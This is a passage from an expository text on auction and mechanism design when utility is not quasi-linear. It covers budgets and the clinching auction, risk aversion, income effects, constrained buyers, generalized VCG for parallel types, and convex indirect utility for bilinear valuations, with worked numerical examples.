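where α_i is a positive constant. Each dollar paid costs this agent α_i units of utility. Dividing by α_i gives v_i/α_i − p_i, which ranks all menu items and lotteries in the same order. The designer can therefore treat v_i/α_i as the valuation, and the results about truthfulness, VCG payments and virtual values still hold.

However, the sum of valuations no longer measures welfare. Suppose two agents want the same picture. It is worth 6 units of utility to agent 1, who has α = 1, and 12 units to agent 2, who is poorer and has α = 3. They would pay at most 6 and 4 dollars, so VCG gives the picture to agent 1, although agent 2 would gain twice as much if their utility scales are comparable. A designer who knows both constants can multiply each agent's willingness to pay by α_i. The resulting mechanism is an affine maximizer, which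 is still truthful and gives the picture to agent 2. The designer cannot make this correction if the constants are private, because an agent with a value of 12 and α = 3 makes the same choices as one with a value of 4 and α = 1.

### Hard budgets and efficiency

A buyer with a hard budget b_i has utility

u_i = x_i·t_i − p_i if p_i ≤ b_i, and −∞ otherwise.

Here x_i is a number of identical units and t_i is the value of each unit. Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan (2012), in *Multi-unit auctions with budget limits*, give the example of advertising auctions at Google and Yahoo, where budgets may be more concrete to advertisers than their valuations.

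When buyers have budget limits, an outcome can be Pareto efficient without maximizing the sum of values. An outcome is efficient if the seller sells every unit and no buyer holds a unit that someone with a higher value could still afford to buy from them. Many outcomes satisfy this condition, including giving every unit for free to the buyer with the highest value.

When budgets are public, the clinching auction, which Lawrence Ausubel designed in 2004, is a truthful way to reach an efficient outcome. The seller gradually raises the price per unit, and the buyers state how many units they want. Whenever a buyer's rivals together want fewer units than remain, the buyer "clinches" the difference at the current price.

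Suppose a seller has two identical prints. Buyer 1 values each print at 6 dollars and has 5 dollars to spend. Buyer 2 values each at 4 dollars and has 6 dollars to spend.

- When the price passes 2.50, buyer 1 can afford only one print, so buyer 2 clinches the other for 2.50.
- Buyer 2 has 3.50 left and drops out when the price passes that amount, so buyer 1 clinches the second print for 3.50.

Buyer 1 still has 1.50, which is too little to buy the other print from buyer 2, so the outcome is efficient.

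If budgets are private, buyer 1 can do better by overstating their budget as 5.80. Buyer 1 then appears able to afford two prints until the price reaches 2.90, and buyer 2 pays 2.90 for the first one. This leaves buyer 2 with only 3.10, so buyer 1 gets the second print for 3.10 instead of 3.50.

Dobzinski and colleagues proved that with at least two units, at least two buyers and private budgets, no deterministic auction is truthful, individually rational and always Pareto efficient, unless the seller puts money in. Their proof first shows that for two buyers with public budgets, the clinching auction is the only one with these properties, apart from tie-breaking. An auction with these properties for private budgets would have to match the clinching auction for every pair of budgets, and buyers could then manipulate it as in the example.

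The difficulty arises because budgets are private, not because they are tight. If all budgets are known to be zero, the seller can hand out the units without looking at the reports, and if all budgets are known to be unlimited, VCG works. Selling a single item also causes no difficulty, because a buyer in a second-price auction can report the smaller of value and budget.

Randomization partly overcomes this problem. *Incentive Compatible Budget Elicitation in Multi-unit Auctions* (2009) presents a randomized mechanism that is Pareto efficient and truthful with private budgets. It applies to an infinitely divisible good, for which buyers never gain by understating their budgets. To discourage overstatement, the seller can replace a payment with a lottery that sometimes charges the full reported budget, so a buyer who exaggerates risks a bill they cannot pay.

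Selling different items makes the problem harder. Dütting, Henzinger and Starnberger (2012), in *Auctions with Heterogeneous Items and Budget Limits*, showed that if buyers have a separate value for each item, no mechanism, randomized or not, can combine truthfulness, individual rationality and Pareto efficiency, even when budgets are public. If a single number determines each buyer's values, a randomized mechanism can achieve all three, even with private budgets.

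Pareto efficiency may also be the wrong goal. *Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets* (2013) argues that designers rarely want Pareto efficiency alone, and that a uniqueness result leaves them no choice among Pareto-efficient mechanisms to suit their other aims.

### Hard budgets and revenue

*The Optimal Mechanism for Selling to a Budget-Constrained Buyer* (Che and Gale, 2000) gives an example in which treating the smaller of a buyer's value and budget as the buyer's real value halves the seller's revenue.

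If a single buyer's value for an item is uniform between 0 and 1 and their budget is 2, the seller does best by posting a price of 1/2, which earns 1/4 on average. If instead the value is 2 and the budget is uniform between 0 and 1, the smaller of the two numbers has the same distribution as before, but the seller can earn more by selling chances of getting the item. The buyer may choose any probability x and pays 2x in advance, so a buyer with a budget of 0.6 buys a 30 percent chance. Every buyer spends their whole budget, and the seller earns 1/2 on average.

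Chances are also useful when both numbers are private. Suppose that the value and the budget are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Che and Gale found that the optimal price for a chance x is approximately

1 − 0.143·(18.49 − 10.49x)^(2/3).

The seller charges about 0.43 for a sure sale and less per percentage point for smaller chances. This earns about 0.193 on average, compared with 0.148 from selling only the whole item at the best single price, 1/3. Selling chances at a constant rate of about 0.42 for a full chance already earns 0.192, so almost all of the gain comes from selling chances rather than from varying the rate.

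The seller can gain still more by checking that buyers have the money they claim. Suppose that the value v is uniform between 0 and 1 and the budget is always 2 − v. The budget never prevents a purchase, but it reveals the value. The seller asks for a refundable deposit and charges 2 minus the deposit. To get the lowest price, the buyer deposits the whole budget, 2 − v, and so pays v. The seller therefore earns the item's full value, which averages 1/2, compared with 1/4 from the best posted price.

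Optimal menus for buyers with private budgets can contain infinitely many options. *Evaluating the Performance of Approximation Mechanisms under Budget Constraints* (Carbajal and Mu'alem, 2026) studies how much revenue a seller loses by offering a short menu, when there is one item and one buyer, who pays only if they receive it. If values and budgets lie between two known positive bounds, fairly short menus come as close to the optimal revenue as the seller likes, even if value and budget are correlated. If values and budgets can be arbitrarily large, or arbitrarily close to zero, no fixed menu length guarantees any positive share of the optimal revenue. For some distributions with infinitely many types, no finite menu guarantees a positive share, even when value and budget are independent. If the budget is public, two options besides "nothing" are always enough.

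These failures are worst cases over all distributions. In the uniform example, a single price earns about three quarters of the revenue from the best menu of chances.

### Risk aversion

A buyer who is averse to risk in money may have the utility

u_i = f(v_i(x_i, t_i) − p_i),

where f is increasing and concave, so each additional dollar of gain adds less utility than the one before. As the previous section explained, this makes no difference in a truthful mechanism without lotteries, but it can change how buyers bid in other auctions.

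Take two buyers with independent values uniform on [0, 1], and let f be the square root. In a second-price auction, they still report honestly, and the seller earns 1/3. In an auction where the winner pays their own bid, a risk-neutral buyer with value t bids t/2. A risk-averse buyer bids more to reduce the risk of losing. If the other buyer bids two thirds of their value, a bid of b wins with probability 3b/2, and the buyer maximizes

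√(t − b) · 3b/2.

The best bid is b = 2t/3, so this is an equilibrium. The higher value averages 2/3, so the seller earns 2/3 · 2/3 = 4/9 on average. This is more than the 5/12 from Myerson's auction with its reserve price, which is optimal when buyers are risk-neutral.

In 1984, Eric Maskin and John Riley worked out how a seller can best exploit buyers' risk aversion. In their optimal auctions, a buyer who reports a low value faces more risk, for instance by having to pay even after losing. Buyers with high values are then less tempted to understate them. To design such an auction, the seller must know how risk-averse the buyers are, which Myerson's risk-neutral model does not require.

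### Income effects

A person who gets richer may be willing to pay more for the same photograph. Suppose a buyer has w dollars and utility

u = x + √(w − p),

where x is the probability of getting the photograph. With 9 dollars, the buyer would pay up to 5, because 1 + √4 = √9. With 16 dollars, the same buyer would pay up to 7. Economists call a good normal if people want more of it as they become richer.

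With such buyers, a lottery can be better for everyone than a sale. Suppose that two buyers each have 16 dollars. A second-price auction earns the seller 7 dollars and leaves both buyers as well off as before. The seller could instead sell each buyer a half chance of getting the item, with payment due before the draw. Each would pay up to 3.75 dollars, since 1/2 + √12.25 = 4, so the seller earns 7.50 dollars and the buyers are no worse off. A large payment hurts a buyer more per dollar than a small one, so dividing the payment between the two buyers reduces the total harm.

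Brian Baisa showed in 2017 that a seller facing enough buyers with income effects can earn more by selling probabilities of winning than by using a standard auction. His model places few restrictions on preferences.

Efficiency is difficult again when buyers want several units. Baisa's *Efficient Multi-unit Auctions for Normal Goods* (2020) shows that with three or more bidders, each with a single number as type, no mechanism that satisfies a natural monotonicity condition is truthful, individually rational, Pareto efficient and free of subsidies. Under this condition, a bidder must not win fewer units when their own demand rises and their rivals' reported demands fall. The result also applies to the clinching auction, which loses its good properties even with public budgets if each further unit is worth less to a bidder than the one before.

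### Advertisers with a return target

Many online advertisers instruct software to get as much value as possible while keeping a minimum return on spending. If the target is τ dollars of value per dollar spent, the software acts as if its utility were

u = total value if total value ≥ τ · total payment, and −∞ otherwise.

Suppose τ = 1 and two advertising slots are each worth 10 dollars, but one costs 2 dollars and the other costs 15. A quasi-linear buyer would refuse the second slot because it loses 5 dollars. The software buys both, because the 8-dollar gain on the first slot covers that loss and the total value of 20 dollars still exceeds the total price of 17.

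The best bid in one auction therefore depends on the prices in all the others, and bidding one's value in each second-price auction is no longer optimal. Competition between such bidders can also misallocate the slots. Gagan Aggarwal, Ashwinkumar Badanidiyuru and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2019 that an equilibrium across many second-price auctions can then lose as much as half of the achievable value, but no more.

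The software also violates an assumption weaker than quasi-linearity. The menu principle assumes that agents prefer to pay less, but the software is indifferent between paying 2 and 5 dollars for the first slot if it buys nothing else. Researchers usually assume that it chooses the lower payment in such ties.

### Constrained buyers and Myerson's auction

Other buyers want to maximize value minus price but cannot make every bid that would help them. For example, a buyer may refuse any risk of a loss, or a seller may check bids against documents, so the buyer cannot bid above their value. *Optimal Auction Design for Constrained Buyers* (Berzack, Oshman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) models such buyers with the usual quasi-linear utility, except that it drops to −∞ when a bid or an outcome violates the constraint.

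Three foundations of Myerson's theory fail for these buyers: the revelation principle; the envelope theorem, which derives a buyer's utility from the allocation rule; and Myerson's lemma, which states that truthful auctions never give less to buyers with higher values and that the allocation determines the payments.

Berzack and colleagues illustrate the lemma's failure with an example of two units and one buyer, who values each unit at between 5 and 7 dollars and refuses any risk of a loss.

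- If the buyer reports less than 6, they get both units for 10 dollars.
- If the buyer reports 6 or more, they get one unit and pay either 6 dollars or nothing, with equal probability.

A buyer with a value of 5 gains nothing by reporting it honestly. Reporting 6 would gain the buyer 5 − 3 = 2 dollars on average, but the buyer doesn't do it because they might have to pay 6 for a unit worth 5. Buyers with values above 6 prefer the single unit. The auction is therefore truthful, even though a higher value leads to fewer units.

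Berzack and colleagues proved that, for a large family of constraints on buyers' behavior, a seller cannot earn more from buyers who have fewer ways to lie. The constraints must let a buyer with a high value do whatever a buyer with a low value can do, and must never stop an honest buyer from making an immediate purchase that cannot cause a loss. A hard budget violates the second condition.

Under these constraints, Myerson's auction still maximizes revenue. The corresponding auctions also remain optimal if the seller wants to maximize the sum of values or any weighted mixture of the two goals. The result covers several buyers, several identical units, and irregular distributions that require ironing.

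The proof starts from the half of Myerson's argument that survives. Buyers can always understate their values, so a buyer's utility still rises with their value at a rate of at least Q(t), which is now the expected number of units. Myerson's payment formula therefore becomes an upper limit:

P(t) ≤ t·Q(t) − ∫_0^t Q(s) ds.

Some allocation rules are not truthful when the seller raises all payments to this limit, so Berzack and colleagues change the allocation and the payments together.

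In one example, two buyers have values uniform on [1, 2]. Buyer 1 gets 1.2 units on average when reporting less than 1.9 and 1 unit when reporting more. The designer can relabel the reports, treating those below 1.1 as if they were above 1.9 and shifting the others down by 0.1. Since values below 1.1 and above 1.9 are equally likely, buyer 2 faces the same probabilities as before. Buyer 1 now gets more for a higher report, so the designer can charge Myerson's payments. Repeating this for each buyer turns any auction into one of Myerson's kind without reducing revenue or the sum of values.

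The analysis changes if the designer wants to maximize consumer surplus, the winner's value minus the payment. Suppose three buyers have values uniform on [0, 1] for one item. If the buyers are unconstrained, the best auction gives the item to a random buyer for free, for an expected surplus of 0.5. Finding the buyer with the highest value would require payments that reduce the surplus by more than the better allocation adds.

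If the buyers refuse any risk of a loss, a small threat is enough. The item goes to the highest bidder, who pays their full bid b_1 with probability

(1/10)·(b_2/b_1),

where b_2 is the second-highest bid, and otherwise pays nothing. The expected payment is b_2/10, which the winner's own bid does not affect. A buyer who would have lost could win only by bidding more than their value, and might then have to pay that bid, so they stay honest. The highest of the three values is 3/4 on average and the second-highest is 1/2, so consumer surplus is 3/4 − 1/20 = 0.7. Making the charge even less likely brings it as close to 0.75 as the designer wants.

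Unconstrained buyers would all exaggerate in this auction. The example therefore depends on buyers who refuse even a tiny chance of a loss. This refusal may describe a firm's internal bidding rule better than an individual's attitude to risk.

Berzack and colleagues also consider buyers who cannot go into temporary debt during a multi-stage auction. The designer can sell the first unit at a price that only high-value buyers can accept, then give those who buy it the remaining units for free. A low-value buyer would gain overall by accepting, but cannot bear the first-stage loss.

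### When willingness to pay can replace value

The results so far concern sales. In *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, Ma and colleagues asked how far one can depart from quasi-linearity when a group chooses one outcome for everybody. They write u_a(z) for an agent's utility if the group chooses outcome a and the agent pays z. They assume that u_a decreases continuously in z, and that a large enough payment makes any outcome worse for the agent than getting the least preferred outcome for free.

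An agent's willingness to pay for outcome a, written p_a, is the payment at which the agent is indifferent between getting a and getting its least preferred outcome for free. For a quasi-linear agent, this is the value of a minus the value of the least preferred outcome. The designer could try to run VCG on willingness to pay instead of value.

The office example from the previous section shows what can go wrong. Suppose agent 1 is quasi-linear and values pictures A, B and C at 1, 0.50 and 0 dollars. Agent 2 values them at 0, 4 and 5 but has a budget of 2. Agent 2 would pay 2 dollars for either B or C, so the totals are 1 for A, 2.50 for B and 2 for C. VCG picks B and charges agent 2 the loss to agent 1, which is 0.50. For C, agent 2 would have paid 1 dollar and had a utility of 5 − 1 = 4 instead of 4 − 0.50 = 3.50. Agent 2 can get C by pretending to have no interest in B. (Strictly speaking,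 a hard budget violates the continuity assumption, but a very steep drop in utility beyond 2 dollars has the same effect.)

The mechanism fails because willingness to pay hides the fact that agent 2 prefers C to B whenever both are cheap. It works if the agent's extra willingness to pay for C over B is the same at every price level. Ma and colleagues call an agent's type parallel if, for any outcomes a and b where a is at least as good as b when both are free,

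u_a(z + p_a − p_b) = u_b(z) for every z from 0 to p_b.

A parallel type's utility depends only on the surplus, willingness to pay minus payment, at least within the range of payments that matters. The risk-averse buyer with utility f(v − p) and an agent with utility v − αp are both parallel types. A parallel type's utility need not be linear in money, but the agent chooses from a menu without lotteries as a quasi-linear agent would.

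For parallel types, the generalized VCG mechanism chooses the outcome that maximizes

C_a + Σ_i k_i·p_{i,a},

where the weights k_i are not negative and the constants C_a can be any numbers. The payments follow the usual VCG formula, with willingness to pay in place of value. The mechanism is truthful and individually rational, and never pays money to an agent. Ma and colleagues also extended Roberts' theorem. With at least three outcomes and parallel types that can have any pattern of willingness to pay, no other deterministic mechanism has these properties and can select every outcome.

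Beyond parallel types, almost nothing is left. The dictatorship theorem has three conditions:

- there are at least three outcomes;
- for every agent, the possible types include parallel types with every pattern of willingness to pay;
- for all agents except at most one, at least one possible type is not parallel.

Under these conditions, any deterministic mechanism that is truthful, individually rational, able to select every outcome and free of subsidies is a fixed-price dictatorship. One agent chooses among outcomes with fixed prices, and the other agents' preferences can matter only when that agent is indifferent.

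The office example shows the idea of the proof. If both agents were quasi-linear, the mechanism would have to be of the VCG kind, and here we use ordinary VCG. Agent 2's prices cannot depend on its own report, so they must stay the same when agent 2 has a budget. There are two possible reports by agent 1 to consider.

| Agent 1's values for A, B, C | Agent 2's prices for A, B, C | Agent 2's choice |
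|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.50, 0 | 0, 0.50, 1 | C |
| 2.10, 0.40, 0 | 0, 1.70, 2.10 | B, because C is too expensive |

Agent 1 also faces a menu whose prices depend only on agent 2's report, which is the same in both rows. In the first row, agent 1 must be willing to choose C although B is worth 0.50 more to them, so B must cost at least 0.50 more than C. In the second row, agent 1 must be willing to choose B, which is worth only 0.40 more to them than C, so B can cost at most 0.40 more, and no prices satisfy both conditions.

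For some types that are not parallel, the designer can restore truthfulness by adding a flat fee to one agent's payment, but this violates individual rationality. The two-slopes theorem rules out such repairs when preferences vary more. It assumes that an agent's utility from outcome a at payment z is either v_a − α·z or v_a − β·z, where v_a can be any real number, α and β are different positive numbers, and the slope may differ between outcomes. With at least three outcomes, every deterministic truthful mechanism that can select all of them is then a fixed-price dictatorship, even if it violates individual rationality or pays subsidies. This is true however close α and β are, and even if the designer knows both.

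The problem arises when the rate changes with the outcome. The constant rate at the beginning of this section was harmless, even when it wasn't 1, because it applied to every outcome.

The theorem is less restrictive in practice than it sounds because it requires exact truthfulness. If the slopes are 1 and 1.01, VCG run on willingness to pay is no longer truthful, but lying can increase an agent's gain over the worst outcome by at most 1 percent. A budget causes larger failures, as the office example shows. Like Roberts' theorem, this one rarely applies to sales, because buyers usually care only about what they themselves receive.

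### Monotonicity and revenue without quasi-linearity

Posting a fixed price is a truthful mechanism whatever the buyers' income effects, by the menu principle. Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa (2020), in *Mechanism design without quasilinearity*, show that much of the rest of the theory also has a counterpart when utility is not quasi-linear.

They replace a fixed valuation with one that depends on a starting point. Let V(a; b, p) be the payment for outcome a that would make an agent indifferent between getting a and getting b for p dollars. For a quasi-linear agent, it is p plus the difference between the two values. In the truthful mechanisms they study, two conditions hold:

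- each outcome has one price, whatever type receives it;
- if one type gets a, and another type gets b for p dollars, then V(a; b, p) is at least as high for the first type as for the second.

The second condition corresponds to weak monotonicity. Kazumura and colleagues proved that the two conditions together are also sufficient for truthfulness if the set of possible preferences is varied enough. Examples include the set of all preferences over outcomes and payments that change continuously with money, and some sets that are arbitrarily close to the set of quasi-linear preferences.

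Revenue equivalence takes a stricter form without quasi-linear utility. With quasi-linear agents, the allocation rule determines an agent's payments only up to a constant, but with enough variety in income effects, it determines them completely. Suppose a seller charges 5 dollars for a photograph and nothing otherwise. If the seller instead charges 4 dollars for the photograph and pays 1 dollar to everyone who does not buy it, quasi-linear buyers make the same choices as before. A buyer with 8.90 dollars and the square-root utility from above would pay at most 4.97 dollars for the photograph, and so refuses the first offer. Under the second offer, buying still costs 5 dollars more than refusing, but the extra dollar raises this buyer's limit to 5.29 dollars, so the buyer accepts. The new payments therefore lead to a different allocation.

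A seller who wants revenue has no reason to pay agents who receive the worst outcome, such as no photograph. For any set of preferences, the seller can replace a truthful and individually rational mechanism with one that charges exactly zero for that outcome and never earns less. If buyers have quasi-linear utility, raising all prices by the same amount is enough, but with income effects the seller may have to change who gets what.

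These results describe truthful mechanisms but do not guarantee that an attractive one exists. In the best-known case where one does exist, every buyer wants at most one object.

### Buyers who want only one object

Suppose a seller has several different objects and there are more buyers than objects. Prices form a Walrasian equilibrium if the seller can give every buyer a favourite choice at those prices, possibly nothing, and any unsold object has a price of zero. Without assuming quasi-linear utility, Gabrielle Demange and David Gale showed in 1985 that one such equilibrium has the lowest price for every object at once, and that a mechanism that always uses it is truthful. Economists call this mechanism the minimum Walrasian equilibrium price mechanism.

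Suppose three buyers want at most one photograph each and have these values:

| Buyer | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

Both prices must be at least 2 dollars, because otherwise all three buyers would want a photograph. At 2 dollars each, buyers 1 and 2 both want A. If all buyers have quasi-linear utility, the price of A must rise to 3 dollars, the price at which buyer 2 is equally happy with B.

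Now suppose buyer 2 has only 2.50 in cash and must repay 2 dollars for every dollar borrowed. Buyer 2's utility from B is still 4 − 2 = 2. At a price of 2.75 for A, buyer 2 would borrow 0.25 and get the same utility, 5 − 2.50 − 0.50 = 2. The lowest equilibrium prices are therefore 2.75 for A and 2 for B. VCG run on willingness to pay would charge buyer 1 only 2.50 for A, and buyer 2 would prefer A at that price to B at 2.

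Borrowing costs are a realistic reason to use this mechanism. Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa (2017), in *Strategy-proof multi-object mechanism design*, point out that bidders for spectrum licences usually borrow, and that larger loans carry higher interest rates. They also mention sports teams, whose owners' later spending on marketing may depend on what they paid at the auction.

Kazumura and colleagues showed that, for every combination of preferences, the mechanism also earns the seller at least as much as any deterministic mechanism that is truthful and individually rational, sells every object, pays no subsidies and makes buyers with identical preferences equally well off. This does not contradict Myerson, because a reserve price sometimes leaves an object unsold, which the comparison rules out. The requirement to sell everything suits governments, which often end up reselling objects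 that missed their reserve price.

Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa (2026), in *Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences*, then proved that the mechanism is the only one in this class if buyers may have any continuous preferences over objects and payments. Designers who insist on equal treatment and full sale therefore get Pareto efficiency without requiring it.

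This uniqueness result holds only if the designer allows for income effects. Other mechanisms also satisfy the conditions if the objects are identical, or if the designer knows that all buyers are quasi-linear or that the objects are normal goods. A mechanism must be truthful for every preference the designer considers possible, so a larger set of preferences leaves fewer mechanisms. Assuming unlimited variety in preferences suits a seller who knows nothing about the bidders' finances.

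If the objects are identical, the mechanism becomes a simple extension of the second-price auction. With m objects, the m buyers who would pay the most each get one, and each pays the most that any losing buyer would have paid. *Egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof mechanisms in homogeneous multi-object allocation problems* (Kurashita and Sakai, 2026) reviews several results that single out this auction even when buyers have income effects or soft budget limits.

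They also found that a stronger idea of fairness, egalitarian equivalence, can conflict with efficiency. It requires that every buyer find their result exactly as good as one common combination of object and payment. When buyers outnumber objects by at least two, no truthful, individually rational mechanism without subsidies can meet this requirement and always be efficient. The mechanisms that satisfy everything except efficiency often leave all the objects unsold.

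Most of the positive results fail when buyers want several objects. Kazumura and colleagues note that equilibrium prices may then not exist and that, even when they do, a mechanism that chooses the lowest ones may not be truthful. With income effects, no mechanism for such buyers is both truthful and efficient in general.

### Learned auctions with budgets

In 2018, Zhe Feng, Harikrishna Narasimhan and David Parkes searched numerically for good auctions for budget-limited buyers by adapting a method that trains a neural network to map reports to allocations and payments. The original method maximizes revenue minus a penalty for regret, the most a buyer could have gained by misreporting.

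Budgets required two changes. The designers could not put a utility of −∞ into an average, so they added a separate penalty for payments above a buyer's budget. They also counted the gain from a misreport only if the buyer could afford the resulting payment. In the clinching example, the gain from buyer 1's claim to have 5.80 dollars would count as regret, because buyer 1 can afford the resulting payment of 3.10.

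Feng and colleagues tested the method on problems with known solutions, including a sale to one buyer with a private budget, and came close to the optimal revenue. They then applied it to sales of several units for which nobody had derived the best auction. The approach does not need quasi-linearity, because the computer only has to calculate what a buyer would gain from each lie. However, the resulting auctions are only approximately truthful, and buyers may sometimes have to pay slightly more than their budgets.

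## What is a bilinear valuation, and what does it make possible?

Quasi-linear utility removes payments from the truthfulness condition, but the designer still has to compare every type with every other type. If valuations are also bilinear, the designer can replace all these comparisons with the single requirement that the utility a mechanism gives each type is a convex function of the type. The rest of this section assumes quasi-linear utility.

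### From a constant derivative to the formula

Suppose first that the outcome x and the type t are single numbers, and that the mixed second derivative of the valuation is a constant a. The value of a little more of the outcome then rises by a for each unit of t. Integrating over t and then over x gives

v(x, t) = a·x·t + c(x) + d(t),

where c and d can be any functions. If outcomes and types are lists, a matrix A replaces the number a, and the first term becomes x·At. Each entry of A gives the effect of one part of the type on the marginal value of one part of the outcome.

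The designer can first move any constant from c(x) to d(t), so that c(0) = 0, and then drop d(t) because, as the first section explained, it changes no decision.

Relabelling the type as At removes the matrix, but it can discard information that the designer cares about. Suppose a photograph is worth r + s to a buyer, where r is the pleasure of looking at it and s is its resale value. The sum determines the buyer's choices, but an artist who dislikes resellers also wants to know s. Ma and colleagues therefore use the longer list (At, t) as the new type and add a matching number of zeros to the outcome. The zeros keep the extra entries from affecting the buyer's valuation, and the designer still learns t.

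This leaves the standard form, v(x, t) = x·t + c(x). The function c(x) allows for diminishing returns. For example, a magazine may license a photograph for x months and value the license at x·t − x²/2. The first three months are worth 5.50, 4.50 and 3.50 dollars to a magazine with t = 6, and 3.50, 2.50 and 1.50 dollars to one with t = 4. For both magazines, each month is worth 1 dollar less than the one before. The formula cannot describe magazines that differ in how quickly the value of an additional month falls, because c(x) must be the same for every type.

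### Why utility is convex in the type

Consider one agent and hold the other agents' reports fixed, so that the agent faces a fixed menu with a price p(x) for each item x. The item gives type t a utility of

x·t + c(x) − p(x).

As a function of t, this is a straight line, or a plane if the type has several entries. Its slope is x, and its height at t = 0 is c(x) − p(x). The agent picks the best item, so the indirect utility is

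U(t) = max over x of [x·t + c(x) − p(x)].

For example, suppose a seller offers a photograph for 4 dollars or a 50% chance of getting it for 1 dollar. Then U(t) is the largest of 0, t/2 − 1 and t − 4. U is flat up to t = 2, rises with slope 1/2 up to t = 6, and then rises with slope 1.

The maximum of any collection of lines or planes is convex, which means that a type between two others never gets more than the corresponding weighted average of their utilities. Suppose type t is halfway between types r and s and chooses item x. The utility from x is linear in the type, so t gets the average of what r and s would get from x. Types r and s can also choose x but may prefer something else, so the average of their utilities is at least as high. The same argument works for any other weights.

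The slope of U gives the allocation. If type t chooses x, another type s can choose it too, so

U(s) ≥ U(t) + x·(s − t).

The right-hand side is a plane that touches U at t and never rises above it. A vector x with this property is a subgradient of U at t. Where U is smooth, the gradient ∇U(t) is the only subgradient, so x(t) = ∇U(t). Convex functions have a gradient almost everywhere, and where they don't, the agent is indifferent between several items.

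The payment is the difference between the valuation and the utility:

p(t) = t·x(t) + c(x(t)) − U(t).

In the example, a buyer with t = 8 has a utility of 4, and the slope of U there is 1, so the buyer gets the photograph and pays 8·1 − 4 = 4 dollars. Myerson used these formulas for a single good, with the slope of U as the probability of winning.

### Every suitable convex function is a mechanism

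The converse is also true. Take any convex function U that is never negative and has at least one subgradient in the set of available outcomes at every type. Give each type t such a subgradient x(t) and charge the payment above. A type s that reports t then gets

x(t)·s + c(x(t)) − p(t) = U(t) + x(t)·(s − t) ≤ U(s).

The inequality is the definition of a subgradient. Because s gets U(s) by reporting honestly, it never gains by lying. It never gains by staying out either, because U(s) is not negative.

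For example, let U(t) = t²/20 for values between 0 and 10 dollars. Its slope is t/10, so a buyer who reports t gets a chance of t/10 and pays t²/10 − t²/20 = t²/20. A buyer with a value of 6 pays 1.80 dollars for a 60 percent chance.

A designer who sells lotteries over several goods to one buyer can therefore search over functions U that are convex, start at zero or higher, and rise by 0 to 1 dollar for each extra dollar the buyer values any good. With several agents, each agent's utility must be convex in their own type for every combination of the others' reports. Curry and colleagues note that the Bayesian version imposes the same condition on utilities averaged over the others' types. By Rockafellar's result, the convexity condition is equivalent to cyclic monotonicity.

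### The convex price list

A designer can also start from prices. Suppose a truthful mechanism gives type t the utility U(t), and the designer wants to put a price on every possible outcome, including those that nobody receives. Offering x at price p(x) leaves all choices intact if no type strictly prefers it to what they already get:

p(x) ≥ x·t + c(x) − U(t) for every t.

The lowest price that satisfies this is

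p(x) = c(x) + max over t of [x·t − U(t)].

The second term is the convex conjugate of U. It is a maximum of functions that are linear in x, so it is convex in x, just as U is convex in t. If some type t already receives x, then x keeps its old price, because truthfulness means no other type would gain by taking x at that price, and so the maximum occurs at t. Every other outcome gets the lowest price at which no type strictly prefers it, so adding it to the menu changes nothing.

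A designer therefore loses nothing by considering only pricing rules for which p(x) − c(x) is convex. In the example with U(t) = t²/20, x·t − t²/20 is largest at t = 10x, so a chance x costs 5x² dollars. Ma and colleagues build this convexity into the neural network that sets their prices.

The price itself need not be convex. Suppose c(x) = −x² and the seller charges 2x − x² for an amount x between 0 and 1. Half a unit costs 0.75 dollars and a whole unit costs 1 dollar, so larger purchases are cheaper per unit. Subtracting c(x) from the price leaves 2x, which is convex. The discount of x² matches the diminishing returns that all types share.

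### Two goods with uniform values

Suppose a seller offers photographs A and B to one buyer. Their values to the buyer, t_A and t_B, are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the value of the pair is their sum. If the seller sells the photographs separately, the best price for each is 1/2, which gives an expected revenue of 1/4 per photograph and 1/2 in total.

The seller can earn more by selling only the pair. At a price q of at most 1, the buyer refuses when t_A + t_B < q, which has probability q²/2. Revenue is q·(1 − q²/2), which reaches its maximum of about 0.544 at q = √(2/3) ≈ 0.816. Bundling helps because buyers differ less in their total value than in their values for each photograph. A buyer with values of 0.8 and 0.1 and one with 0.1 and 0.8 prefer different photographs, but each would pay up to 0.9 for the pair.

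Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent found the optimal menu in 2006. It offers either photograph for 2/3 and the pair for

p = (4 − √2)/3 ≈ 0.862.

The buyer's indirect utility is

U(t) = max(0, t_A − 2/3, t_B − 2/3, t_A + t_B − p).

This function has four flat pieces, each with a constant gradient:

| Purchase | Types who choose it | Gradient of U | Probability | Contribution to revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
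| Nothing | Both values below 2/3, total below 0.862 | (0, 0) | 0.333 | 0 |
| A | t_A above 2/3, t_B below 0.195 | (1, 0) | 0.065 | 0.043 |
| B | t_B above 2/3, t_A below 0.195 | (0, 1) | 0.065 | 0.043 |
| A and B | Both values above 0.195, total above 0.862 | (1, 1) | 0.536 | 0.462 |

Expected revenue is (12 + 2√2)/27 ≈ 0.549.

U is continuous where two pieces meet, but its gradient jumps. For a buyer with t_B = 0.1, the gradient jumps from (0, 0) to (1, 0) when t_A passes 2/3, because the buyer starts to purchase A. For a buyer with t_A = 0.8, it jumps from (1, 0) to (1, 1) when t_B passes 0.195, the extra charge for adding B. If both values are 0.431, the buyer is indifferent between buying nothing and buying the pair, and the gradient jumps from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

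The pair costs much less than two single photographs, but the conjugate pricing rule is still convex. Under this rule, a half chance of A costs 1/3, and a coin toss between A and B costs 0.431, which is half the price of the pair and well below the 2/3 price of either photograph alone. These lotteries could appear on the menu, but no type would strictly prefer them.

Also offering the photographs individually adds little revenue. Ma and colleagues point out that selling only the pair earns more than 99 percent of the optimum. The individual offers mainly attract buyers who would not pay 0.816 for the pair but will pay 2/3 for A, such as one with values of 0.75 and 0.05.

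### Proving that no menu does better

For a general distribution with density f, and with c(x) = 0, the seller maximizes

∫ [t·∇U(t) − U(t)]·f(t) dt

over the convex functions allowed. Averaging two such functions gives another one, whose revenue is the average of the two revenues. This makes the task a convex program, in which any solution that small changes cannot improve is optimal overall. A concave c(x), which represents diminishing returns, preserves this property, but other forms of c(x) can destroy it.

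A convex program usually has a dual, a minimization problem whose solutions give upper limits on the original objective. In *Strong Duality for a Multiple-Good Monopolist*, Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos (2014) found the dual of the seller's problem when there is one buyer, whose value for a bundle is the sum of their values for the goods in it. The dual is an optimal transport problem, the problem of moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost.

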